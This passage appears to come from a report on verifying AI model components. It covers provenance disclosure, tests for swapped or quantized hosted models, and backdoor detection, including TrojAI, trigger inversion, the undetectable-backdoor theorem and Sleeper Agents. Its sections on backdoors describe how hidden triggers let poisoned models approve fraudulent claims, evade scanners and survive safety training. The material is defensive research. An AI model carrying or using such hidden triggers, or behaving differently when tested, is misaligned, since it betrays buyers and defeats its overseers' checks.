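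Cursor soon confirmed it. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) states that the company extended Kimi K2.5 with further pretraining, mostly on code, followed by reinforcement learning. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called leaving Kimi out of the announcement "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Moonshot said that Cursor had used the model through Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. The disclosure was late, but there is no sign that Cursor stole anything.

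None of the three lineage tests would have helped Cursor's customers, who used Composer 2 as a service and never had its weights. A signature wouldn't have helped either, because Cursor could have truthfully signed the model as its own release. The clue to the model's origin was a label that anybody could have changed, which the two companies later confirmed was accurate. An independent auditor with access to both sets of weights could have tested whether they were related, but would have got the same score whether or not Cursor had permission.

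Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the Kimi base, according to Vibecoded's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*. That figure may be a fair measure of how much work Cursor did, but it is a poor guide to how much of Kimi's behaviour remains, since later training doesn't necessarily remove a flaw in the base.

A customer who cared only about how well Composer 2 wrote code lost nothing by not knowing its origin. But a customer with rules about licences or countries of origin couldn't apply them, and anyone who later heard of a fault in Kimi K2.5 would not have known to check Composer 2. Robinson promised to name the base model in future announcements. When Composer 2.5 came out on 18 May, *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) could report the same day that the new model used the same Kimi checkpoint.

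### If the record were perfect

Suppose the insurer had every kind of evidence described in this section for its claims adapter: a valid signature, a complete bill of materials, a zero-knowledge proof of the fine-tuning and a lineage score of 0.99 against the stated base model. The insurer would know which examples the maker used and how the training went. If the data contained no flood claims, it could see that the adapter might handle them badly.

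It still wouldn't know what the adapter had learned from the training examples. If most of the fraudulent claims in the data came from one city, the adapter might have learned to flag claims from that city instead of recognising fraud, even though every entry in the record was true.

The Coalition for Secure AI's scheme allows signed claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a test. The signature shows who reported the score and for which file, but someone still has to choose and run the test.

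## What specification could a model component be tested against?

A buyer can check an aircraft bolt's dimensions, alloy and strength against its published standard, and nobody argues about what a bolt is for.

A language model comes with documents that resemble a specification but are less useful for testing. The model card describes the model, usually without guaranteeing anything. Benchmark scores measure performance, but they rarely come with a required score. Some developers also publish a behaviour policy, which sets out how the model should act, for example by refusing to help with fraud. This is closer to a specification, but people can disagree about whether a particular answer breaks it, and the policy has to cover anything a user might type.

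So a buyer has to pick something narrower to test. It could require the component to behave like a particular reference model, to reach a certain level on a task, or never to do certain things. The last requirement is the hardest to verify, because the behaviour may appear only in response to a trigger that nobody tries. The other two are ordinary measurement problems, and researchers have made good progress on them.

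### Comparing a hosted model with the original

A buyer who has the weight file can check its identity with a hash. But many buyers rent a model that another company runs, and they see only the text it returns. That company can save money by quantizing the weights or by quietly sending requests to a smaller model.

Comparing single answers doesn't help much, because a model usually picks each token partly at random. A two-sample test compares many answers at once:

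1. Collect several answers to each of a set of prompts, both from the reference weights on a trusted machine and from the hosted service.
2. Score how alike any two answers to the same prompt are, for example by counting the positions where they have the same token.
3. Calculate the average likeness within the reference answers (R), within the service's answers (S) and between the two groups (B). The distance is D = R + S − 2B.
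4. Shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate D each time. If the real D is bigger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the models probably differ.

If both groups come from the same model, answers from different groups are about as alike as answers from the same group, so D is close to zero.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed this test for language models. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, it caught quantized or watermarked copies 77.4% of the time in the median case. They then tried it on 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models from nine companies, at a cost of less than $1 per audit, and 11 failed. Perplexity's failed every time, and its copy of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose versions all passed. The paper discloses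 this.)

The test could also detect light fine-tuning more than half the time. A lineage test, by contrast, hardly reacts to fine-tuning.

### Catching a partial swap

A provider can make substitution harder to detect by doing it only some of the time. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed a quantized model's answers into the original model's. When 20% of the answers came from the quantized model, the two-sample test did no better than chance.

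Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, get further with a method called IRIS, which asks the service for random numbers or strings. Models are bad at being random, and each is bad in its own way. Suppose the provider sends a fraction ε of requests to a substitute, and the substitute gives an answer that the real model would almost never give with probability q. The chance that m requests all miss it is

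(1 − εq)^m

If ε is 10% and q is 50%, 59 requests bring that chance below 5%. In trials with 17 commercial models, IRIS typically needed about 8 requests to detect a 40% swap and 64 to detect a 5% swap.

A stricter version used 80 requests and had a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. Across 218 of the 272 pairs of models, it caught 30% swaps 85% of the time on average. The models in the other 54 pairs were too hard to tell apart, often because they were closely related. A cheaper model from the same family is also the obvious substitute for a dishonest provider to use.

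Real services do fail such checks. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. Eleven of the 24 endpoints they tested failed a fingerprint test of the model's identity. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through each of three resellers. The researchers do not call this proof of fraud, since fingerprint results are probabilistic and an unreliable service can also give bad answers.

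### How much difference is acceptable?

IRIS could also distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers that served the same open-weight model. A specification that defined "the same" as statistically indistinguishable would therefore be useless, because almost no two providers would count as serving the same model.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more useful specification, which fixes the model's weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. The checker reruns the provider's output with the same seed and measures any disagreement. When the provider is honest, over 98% of tokens match. The rest differ because of rounding, so the checker first measures how much several acceptable set-ups disagree and then looks for larger disagreement. With 300 tokens of output, the method could almost perfectly identify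 a copy quantized to 4 bits.

Someone still has to decide which set-ups are acceptable. For one Qwen model, switching to another common software package changed the output about as much as deliberately reducing the model's precision did. Karvonen and colleagues left that package out of their main comparison, but said that users have to decide which differences to accept.

They also tried a simpler version, with random sampling switched off, on five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's output was close to full precision, and SiliconFlow's looked like the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the gap. A template turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives, so an old one can change the answers even if the weights are correct. A failed sameness test is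 therefore a reason to ask the provider questions before accusing it of anything.

### Moonshot's vendor verifier

Moonshot AI runs something close to a conformance test for hosted copies of its Kimi models. The test mainly covers tool calls, in which a model uses other software to do something, such as look up an insurance policy.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each provider and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. It measures whether the provider's copy calls tools on the same occasions. P is the share of the provider's tool calls that the official service also made, and R is the share of the official tool calls that the provider also made. They combine into one score:

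F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

It also measures the share of tool calls that have the required format.

The official service doesn't score 100% for F1 when Moonshot runs it again. For the K2 0905 model, it averaged 84%, with a low of 82.71%, and Moonshot set the pass mark at 80%. For K2 Thinking, the average was 76%, the low was 75.81% and the pass mark is 73%. Moonshot doesn't explain why it put both marks just under three points below the lowest official run, but it makes sense to base them on how much the official service's scores vary.

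In November 2025, 12 of 14 outside deployments reached the mark for K2 0905, and 11 of 13 did for K2 Thinking. These four K2 0905 results show why it helps to have both measurements:

| Provider | F1 (pass mark 80%) | Tool calls in the right format |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | At least 80% | 100% |
| Together | At least 80% | 71.96% |
| Groq | 69.52% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.60% | 84.47% |

Groq's tool calls were all correctly formatted, but too many came at different times from the official ones. Together passed on timing, but more than a quarter of its calls were malformed. Five other deployments that reached the F1 mark for timing had format scores between 72% and 76%. Moonshot publishes no pass mark for format, so none of these scores counts as a failure, but an insurer would surely consider it a failure if a quarter of its policy lookups didn't work.

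Moonshot also competes with the providers it grades, and it grades them against its own service. But anyone can repeat part of the test, because Moonshot has published half of the requests. A provider could tune its system to the published requests, but Moonshot could check for this by comparing the provider's scores on the public and private halves.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader verifier that the company released with Kimi K2.6. It adds tests of image reading, long mathematical answers and coding, and gives official scores for some of them, such as 98.4 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Before these tests, the provider must pass a check that, according to EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, confirms that the service rejects sampling settings other than those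 Moonshot requires. Moonshot added this check after finding that wrong settings caused many of the disappointing scores that users reported.

Buyers can compare many providers. *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price tracker's page, listed 26 providers of Kimi K3 in October.

### An acceptance test for the insurer

The insurer cares more about whether its adapter sorts claims properly than about whether the adapter resembles another model. It can write its own specification, requiring the adapter to sort at least 90% of claims as the insurer's senior adjusters would. The insurer should choose that figure before seeing any results, because it will be tempted to lower the figure afterwards.

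It then draws 1,000 recent claims at random, has senior adjusters decide each one, and runs the adapter on them. Suppose the adapter gets 920 right. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n claims is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

which here is 0.86 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the true figure is probably between 90.3% and 93.7%, and the adapter passes. If the insurer had used only 400 claims and found the same 92%, the range would be 89.3% to 94.7%. The adapter might then be below the required level, and the insurer would need more claims to decide.

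The overall figure can hide poor performance on one type of claim. If only 50 of the 1,000 claims involve floods, the margin of error for flood claims is about 7.5 points either way. An insurer that worries about floods should add more flood claims to the test and report their results separately.

Testing for rare but serious errors requires much bigger samples. Suppose the specification also allows the adapter to send at most one in a thousand serious injury claims straight to payment. To show this with 95% confidence, the insurer needs to test about 3,000 serious injury claims with no such mistakes. If 2% of its claims are that serious, it would have to go through about 150,000 old claims to find that many. Most insurers would do better to send every serious injury claim to a person.

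### Why a public score is weaker evidence

The adapter's maker reports a good score on a public claims dataset, but the insurer has reason to discount it. The test questions may have been in the training data (contamination). If a model has memorised 30% of the questions and gets 80% of the others right, it scores 86% on the test but will score only 80% on new claims.

The maker can also tune to the test without training on it. Suppose it builds 20 versions of an adapter, each of which really gets 89% of claims right, tries them all on the same 1,000 public questions and publishes the best result. If their errors are unrelated, the best will typically score nearly 91%. The maker has reported that score truthfully, but the insurer would be wrong to conclude that the adapter meets a 90% standard. The insurer could make the same mistake by trying 20 adapters on its own claims, so it should save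 some claims for a final test of the winner.

Some evaluators keep their questions private to avoid these problems. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports results from a fully private set of office tasks, on which Kimi K3 came second to Claude Fable 5. Keeping the tasks private makes memorisation much less likely, but it also prevents the insurer from checking whether they resemble its own work. The insurer can instead test the adapter on its old claims, which are private and relevant, and can do so on its own machines without showing the claims to anyone.

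A public score may also come from a different model than the one being used. Researchers who asked one of the shadow APIs medical questions could have quoted Google's 83.82% score in good faith while using a model that got most of the answers wrong.

### A result belongs to one configuration

The same model weights can give very different results on different systems, whereas a bolt that passes a strength test in one laboratory should pass in another.

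vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run K2 0905 on vLLM, a popular program for serving models, and put it through Moonshot's verifier. The official service had made 1,286 valid tool calls. The first attempt on vLLM made 218. The software had dropped a setting that tells the template to mark the start of the model's turn, so the model often carried on the conversation as plain text when it should have answered. Once the vLLM and Kimi teams had fixed this and another template problem, valid calls rose to 1,007, without any retraining.

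Another 318 calls were still malformed, often because they were for tools that weren't available in that request. Moonshot's service has a separate component that prevents this. The official score therefore measures the weights and that component together, while somebody who downloads Kimi gets only the weights.

The effect of numerical precision is harder to predict. Cai and colleagues compared several models with their 8-bit copies. On mathematics problems, the small version of Llama 3 scored 20.4% and its copy 15.2%, while the large version and its copy both scored 35.6%. On a graduate-level science test, the large model's copy scored 33.2% and the original 29.6%, a difference that is presumably noise. The small model's drop is doubtful too, because its copy got exactly the same score in all four runs, which is odd when the model samples its answers at random.

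Hardware can also change a model's output, even with random sampling switched off. Karvonen and colleagues cite a study in which the same prompt, sent 1,000 times to a large Qwen model on the same software, produced 80 different answers. The order in which chips add numbers can change with how busy the server is. Most of these differences probably don't affect whether a claim goes to the right team, but a few might.

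The insurer's test report should name the base model, the adapter, the precision, the serving software, the type of chip, the template and the sampling settings. If any of them changes, the insurer can run the same 1,000 claims again and look only at those whose answers changed. Suppose a software update corrects 12 wrong answers and makes 18 right ones wrong. The net loss is six claims, but chance alone would often produce a difference of five or six, so this isn't good evidence that the update did any harm.

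### Where testing works well

These tests are good at finding accidental defects that affect a reasonable share of ordinary inputs. They are also good at detecting falsely labeled components, provided the buyer has a reference to compare against, such as a set of public weights. If the adapter's maker runs an online demonstration, the insurer could compare its download with that. For an unknown adapter with no demonstration or published outputs, there may be no reference, and the insurer can only test how well the adapter does its job.

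A provider can try to cheat by recognising the test. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could spot well-known benchmark questions and send them to the real model, while sending everything else to a cheaper one. The insurer can make this harder by mixing test claims into its normal traffic, where they look like any other claims.

Passing a sameness test, like matching a hash, doesn't rule out faults in the reference, so a perfect copy of a faulty Kimi model would pass Moonshot's verifier.

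## Can tests show that weights hide no harmful behaviour?

No test can show for certain that a model's weights hide no harmful behaviour. Ordinary testing can put an upper bound on how often a model fails on ordinary inputs, and software that examines the weights can find many backdoors, but a careful attacker may evade both.

### What 10,000 clean tests establish

Suppose the insurer decides that its claims model must never approve a claim on a lapsed policy. It runs n such claims and the model approves none of them. As with any honest defect, the chance of this at a true failure rate p is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

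p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 clean tests, the insurer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%. That still allows up to 300 failures in a million requests. To lower the bound to one in a million, the insurer would need three million clean tests.

The bound also assumes that the tests are independent and that the insurer draws them from the same distribution as the claims the model will handle later. Ten thousand claims from a dry year are poor evidence of how the model will handle flood claims. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

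An attacker doesn't draw claims at random. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of five tokens from the model's vocabulary of 100,000. There are 100,000^5, or 10^25, possible sequences. A computer that tried a billion every second would need more than 300 million years to try them all.

The 3/n bound still holds for ordinary claims, but the attacker can put the trigger in every claim they submit.

### Inspecting finished models

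Testers cannot realistically guess the trigger, but something in the weights must respond to it. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, set up the TrojAI programme to look in the weights for such backdoors, which it calls Trojans. According to IARPA's *TrojAI* page, developers increasingly rely on public datasets that are impractical to secure or monitor, and on published models that they modify. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, adds that buyers often have little or no view of how a model was trained by somebody else. So the programme began with the problem of a buyer who has the weights but no reliable provenance.

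Research teams wrote software that estimates the probability that a model has a backdoor. To test the software, the evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models included road-sign classifiers, malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

In each round, NIST gave the teams some models to practise on and kept others secret for the test. Many rounds also had a third set, which NIST used to check whether teams had tuned their software to the test set through repeated submissions. NIST ran the software on its own offline machines. It didn't send the test models to the teams because people could have studied them by hand, and the programme wanted an automatic method. Later rounds had fewer practice models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored.

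The main score was the AUC, the chance that the software rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

### Weight analysis

One family of detectors never runs the model. It works like this:

1. Collect many models of the same kind, some known to be clean and others known to have backdoors.
2. Reduce each model's weights to summary numbers, such as the smallest, largest and average weight in each layer.
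3. Train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart from those numbers.
4. Calculate the same numbers for the suspect model and let the classifier estimate the probability of a backdoor.

Some backdoors leave a fairly crude mark that shows up in simple averages of the weights. The last layer of an image classifier has a row of weights for each possible answer. If a trigger has to make the classifier label any image a "speed limit" sign, the "speed limit" row must respond to a much wider range of images than the others, and it tends to build up unusually large positive weights. One team added up the weights in each row and used a standard statistical test to look for an outlier.

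The arbitrary order of a network's internal units makes weights hard to compare, as it does in lineage tests. One solution is to sort the weights in each layer by size before comparing them. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small classifiers of handwritten digits, each trained from scratch. It made results worse for models that started from the same pretrained weights, presumably because their units were already in the same order and sorting discarded useful information about position.

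Weight analysis can be fast. One system analysed a round of malware detectors in about ten minutes, although a round of object detectors took it 34 hours. Weight analysis tends to do worse on bigger models, which have more spare capacity to hide a backdoor. It also gives the buyer only a probability that a model has a backdoor, with no trigger to test.

The first step also requires provenance, because somebody has to supply models known to be clean, just as a chip laboratory needs a genuine chip for comparison.

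### Trigger inversion

The other family tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Take some clean images and choose an answer that an attacker might want.
2. Add a made-up patch to the images and measure how close the model comes to giving that answer.
3. Calculate which small changes to the patch would bring it closer, make them, and repeat.
4. Do the same for the other possible answers. If one of them needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the model probably has a backdoor.

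This search is far more efficient than guessing because each attempt shows how to adjust the next one. Text is harder to search because a word can't be changed by a small amount. A method called PICCOLO solves this by treating the unknown word as a weighted blend of every word in the vocabulary and adjusting the weights. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the words with the most weight, so it doesn't have to recover the exact trigger.

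For language models, researchers at Purdue and the University of Massachusetts developed BAIT, which searches for the attacker's intended response instead of the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to give one fixed sentence, the model will often complete that sentence once it has the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to several ordinary prompts and looks for one that the model always continues in the same way. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it has 100,000 starting points to try instead of 10^25 triggers. In its developers' tests on 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task.

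BAIT depends on the backdoor's response being a fixed and unusual sequence of words. The insurer's model normally answers in a few words at most, such as "pay" or "refer to fraud team". A backdoor that makes it say "pay" would probably be much harder for BAIT to find, because "pay" is also the right answer to many claims.

Trigger inversion has the advantage that a buyer can test the recovered trigger on the model. Running time varies widely. In one round with a ten-minute limit, existing scanners took an average of 50 hours for each object detector. A new method cut this to a few hundred seconds. These methods also generally assume that the trigger is small and always looks the same.

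### How well the detectors did

These are the best AUCs that Reese and colleagues report for each family in seven of the rounds:

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, September 2021 | – | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Android malware detection, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
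| Detection of malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

Most of these scores are impressive, given that the teams couldn't see the test models. The two object detection rounds show how much the result depends on the practice models. The first used only two model designs and one dataset, which suits a classifier that learns what clean weights look like. The second used more varied designs and datasets, and the score for weight analysis fell from 0.96 to 0.75, while the score for trigger inversion barely changed.

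If backdoors are rare, even a scanner with a high AUC can flag mostly clean models. Suppose one model in a thousand on a public hub has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models but also flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag about 50 clean ones and probably the backdoored one. A flagged model would have only about a 2% chance of having a backdoor, so the buyer would need a second, more specific test, such as trying a recovered trigger.

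### The perfect score on language models

The language model round had only 12 test models. If half had backdoors, as in the programme overall, a detector that caught all six could still have a true miss rate of up to 39%. (For samples this small, the insurer should solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05 exactly instead of using 3/n.)

The backdoors were also easier to find than the evaluators had intended. Each linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response, and training had overfitted the models to the phrases. Given the word "mercury", one model always continued with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger. For a later round, the evaluators kept fixed triggers but changed the response, so that a model might answer a question correctly and then add an advertisement for a fictional product, whose wording could vary each time.

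Reese and colleagues also ran the best detectors on models with less reliable backdoors. The official round had required every trigger to work more than 95% of the time. On 12 models that fell short, the four detectors with perfect scores did worse, and the worst was little better than guessing. A weak backdoor can still be useful to an attacker with several chances. If a trigger works 20% of the time, someone who submits ten fraudulent claims has an 89% chance of getting at least one through.

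In an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors had made much less difference, typically lowering a detector's AUC by less than 0.05. The evidence therefore doesn't show that detectors generally fail on weaker backdoors, but the perfect scores don't carry over to every backdoor in a language model.

The final report's executive summary goes further, calling traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's language models. This claim seems inconsistent with the April 2024 results if it refers to triggers that are fixed phrases. It is more convincing for triggers based on a topic or the course of a conversation, because there may be no particular phrase to reconstruct. The summary recommends combining several safeguards, including model provenance checks, even though the programme set out to help buyers who couldn't see how a model was made.

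### Detectors that learn the wrong thing

A detector can learn the quirks of its practice models instead of what a backdoor looks like. The evaluators took detectors from three image classification rounds and ran each on the models from the other two. Several that had done well in their own round did poorly on models from the other rounds, though one group's later entries worked on a wider range of models.

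They also compared results on the practice, test and reserve sets for one round. Some early entries did very well on the practice models and badly on the other two sets, a clear sign of overfitting. None did much better on the test set than on the reserve set, so the teams don't seem to have learned the secret models' characteristics by submitting repeatedly. These results are good evidence for the test design but less encouraging for a buyer whose suspect model comes from an unfamiliar source.

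Detectors were especially sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector for fine-tuned models that raised no false alarms on models trained with its usual settings, but flagged two of six clean models when the researchers changed the learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms without causing the detector to miss any backdoors. The fix was simple once the researchers had tried another learning rate, but a buyer rarely knows which settings the maker used.

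### Natural trojans

Some models have weaknesses that look like backdoors although nobody planted them. A classifier may learn to associate cows with grass, for example, so that a patch of grass pushes its answer towards "cow". TrojAI calls these natural trojans, and they caused many false alarms.

Scanners can reduce the false alarms by comparing a recovered trigger with the ordinary differences between two kinds of image. If the trigger mostly adds features that already distinguish one kind from the other, it is probably natural. This check improved the accuracy of three existing scanners by 2% to 41%, depending on the scanner and the test.

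For the insurer, though, a natural trojan may not be a false alarm. If its model has learned to approve any claim that mentions a certain repair garage, a fraudster can exploit this whether or not somebody planted it deliberately. An investigator looking for a saboteur needs to know whether it was planted, but a buyer should probably reject the model in either case.

### Scanners from 2026

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training examples. It has the suspect model generate text without a prompt and searches the output for pieces of the poisoned data.

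*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors, missing about one in eight. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In a harder test on six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, the scanner recovered a working trigger for most but not all. It is designed mainly for fixed triggers and has no formal guarantee.

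Memorisation helps less when the trigger is an idea. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. When the model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. The researchers knew what to look for, whereas a buyer would have to notice that one text among 511 others. This tested only the scanner's main assumption, not the whole scanner, but it suggests that a pass is weak evidence that a model has no trigger of this kind.

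Some buyers can only send text to a model and read the replies. For them, *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) proposes feeding each reply back in as the next prompt. Across six fine-tuned open-weight models, this method found a trigger in 2.16% of attempts, compared with 0.83% for repeating the same prompt. Neither method found a trigger in one of the six models. Feeding replies back also produced two false alarms in 1,185 attempts on clean models. Success rates this high suggest that the triggers were much easier to hit than five random tokens, so the method is better suited to catching careless attackers than careful ones.

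### The undetectability theorem

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask whether a bank could ever detect a backdoor in a model that an outside firm trained to approve or reject loans. In their example, the firm secretly builds in the backdoor, then sells applicants a service that changes the last few digits of the amount they ask for so that the bank always says yes.

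In their definition, honest training produces a binary classifier h, while dishonest training produces a binary classifier g and a secret key. Anyone with the key can make a very small change to an input so that g gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish g from h appreciably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

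They prove that such backdoors exist in three settings, each based on an assumption from cryptography or computer science:

| What the tester can examine | Which models | What the proof assumes | What is infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers of both the original and the backdoored model | Any classifier | Nobody can forge a digital signature | Finding even one input on which the two models differ |
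| The weights and the training data | Random Fourier features, a method that learns how to combine random wave-shaped functions of the input | Certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions are hard | Telling whether the model has a backdoor |
| The weights and the training data | Networks with a single hidden layer of random units | Finding a hidden cluster in a random network is hard | Telling whether the model has a backdoor |

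In the first result, finding an input that sets off the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. An insurer that trusts signatures on weight files should therefore also accept that this kind of backdoor would survive any amount of ordinary testing.

In the other two results, the dishonest trainer uses the correct algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers that training needs, so a signed provenance record of the data and code could be entirely accurate even though the model has a backdoor. To rule out the backdoor, the buyer would have to supply the random numbers, get proof that the trainer had drawn them fairly, or have several independent parties generate them together. These measures would work only if the buyer had also specified the training algorithm, and many buyers pay an outside firm because they don't know which algorithm to use.

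### What the theorem leaves open

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This is correct if it means that no detector can work against every possible attacker. Detectors may still be useful against the attackers a buyer is likely to meet. TrojAI's detectors caught many backdoors that the evaluators had made by ordinary methods, and Goldwasser and colleagues themselves think that an attacker who poisoned the training data would probably leave detectable traces.

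The proofs also leave open whether anyone can hide a backdoor in a language model so well that a buyer with the weights could never detect it. The first covers any classifier, but only when the tester can't look inside it. The other two allow the tester to look inside, but apply to models far simpler than a modern language model. Still, the proofs make it unwise to assume that no one can hide a backdoor that well.

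### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer who can't be sure of finding a backdoor could still try to disable any that exists. One way is to train the model a little further, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature-based backdoor can survive this. They also considered adding random noise to each input, which can blur the small changes that trigger the backdoor. This works if the defender knows how large those changes can be. An attacker who knows about the noise can plan for larger changes, and enough noise to stop those may make the model useless.

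TrojAI moved towards removing backdoors in its later years. One method, Selective Amnesia, first trains the model on clean inputs with random labels to erase both the backdoor and the model's ability to do its task, then retrains it on the task with a small set of correct examples. The programme scored each method by multiplying the proportional drop in the backdoor's success rate by the proportion of the model's ability that remained. A method that cut a trigger's success rate from 100% to 40% and kept 90% of the model's accuracy would score 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The best method for image classifiers scored above 0.9, while the top score in a snapshot of the language model leaderboard was 0.52.

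Safety training does not reliably remove backdoors either. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, which Reese and colleagues review, backdoors in language models survived several standard kinds of safety training. Training a model on inputs chosen to make it misbehave sometimes taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a newer technique that disturbs the model's internal activity during training. This technique removed backdoors more successfully in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

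TrojAI's evaluators could score these methods because they had planted the triggers and could test them again afterwards. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can measure how much ability the model has lost, but not whether the backdoor is gone.

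## Are adapters and fine-tunes easier to check than whole models?

A buyer who already trusts the base model has less to check, because only the adapter or the changes made by fine-tuning are new. Several backdoor detectors use this advantage, and one made no mistakes on 300 test adapters, though the attackers in that test weren't trying to evade it. Fine-tuning can also accidentally weaken a base model's safety behaviour, so the base model's test results may no longer apply.

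### Examining only the difference

If the insurer downloads the base model directly from its developer and checks the signature, the stranger who made the claims adapter can't have altered that file. Everything the stranger contributed is in BA, the product of two thin matrices. The adapter adds this product to a matrix W in the base model.

A full fine-tune takes slightly more work to check. The insurer subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tune's to get the difference, ΔW. If the maker trained an adapter and then merged it into the base model, ΔW is just BA again, apart from rounding. The insurer needs the exact version of the base model that the maker started from, and quantizing the fine-tune would add error to ΔW.

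This comparison does not test the base model. If the base model has a backdoor, a clean adapter won't remove it, so the insurer still needs another reason to trust the base.

### Twenty numbers per adapter

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) looks for backdoors without running the model. It examines attention, the part of a language model that lets it use earlier words when it processes the current one. Each layer's attention uses four large matrices, called the query, key, value and output projections, and the detector measures how the adapter changes them in layer 21.

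It is possible to break any matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. A LoRA adapter of rank 16 has at most 16 of them in each ΔW, written σ₁ to σ₁₆ from strongest to weakest. The detector calculates five statistics for each of the four matrices:

1. σ₁, the strength of the strongest pattern
2. the Frobenius norm, √(Σσⱼ²), which measures the overall size of the change
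3. the strongest pattern's share of the total, E = σ₁ / Σσⱼ
4. the entropy, H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, where pⱼ = σⱼ / Σσⱼ, which is high when many patterns share the strength
5. the kurtosis of the entries in ΔW, which is high when a few entries are extreme.

The idea is that a backdoor often links one trigger to one response, and a rule that simple may need only one strong pattern. For example, two changes might each have four singular values that add up to 4. If the first change's values are 1, 1, 1 and 1, its E is 0.25 and its H is 1.39. If the second change's values are 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, its E is 0.93 and its H is 0.35, so it looks more like a backdoor.

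Five statistics for four matrices make 20 numbers per adapter. The detector puts them on a common scale and combines them by logistic regression:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of 20 numbers, and w and b are weights that the detector learns from adapters known to be clean or backdoored. The detector flags any adapter that scores above a threshold.

The researchers calibrated the detector separately for Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using 400 benign and 100 backdoored adapters for each. They fitted the weights on four-fifths of these adapters and chose the threshold using the rest. They then tested the detector on another 50 benign and 50 backdoored adapters, and it was 100% accurate for all three families.

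### How far the perfect score goes

With no misses among 50 backdoored adapters, the true miss rate for one family could still be as high as 5.8%, and the same bound applies to false alarms. Pooling the three families lowers both bounds to 2%.

The bigger limitation is that the test adapters closely resembled the calibration ones. Both sets had the same two kinds of trigger and the same range of poisoning rates, from 1% to 5% of the training data. The benign test adapters came from four of the eight datasets used in calibration. According to the abstract, the test also covered code and classification, but the paper's description of the test set includes neither. Detectors in the TrojAI programme often did worse on models from another round, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues leave tougher tests of this sort to future work.

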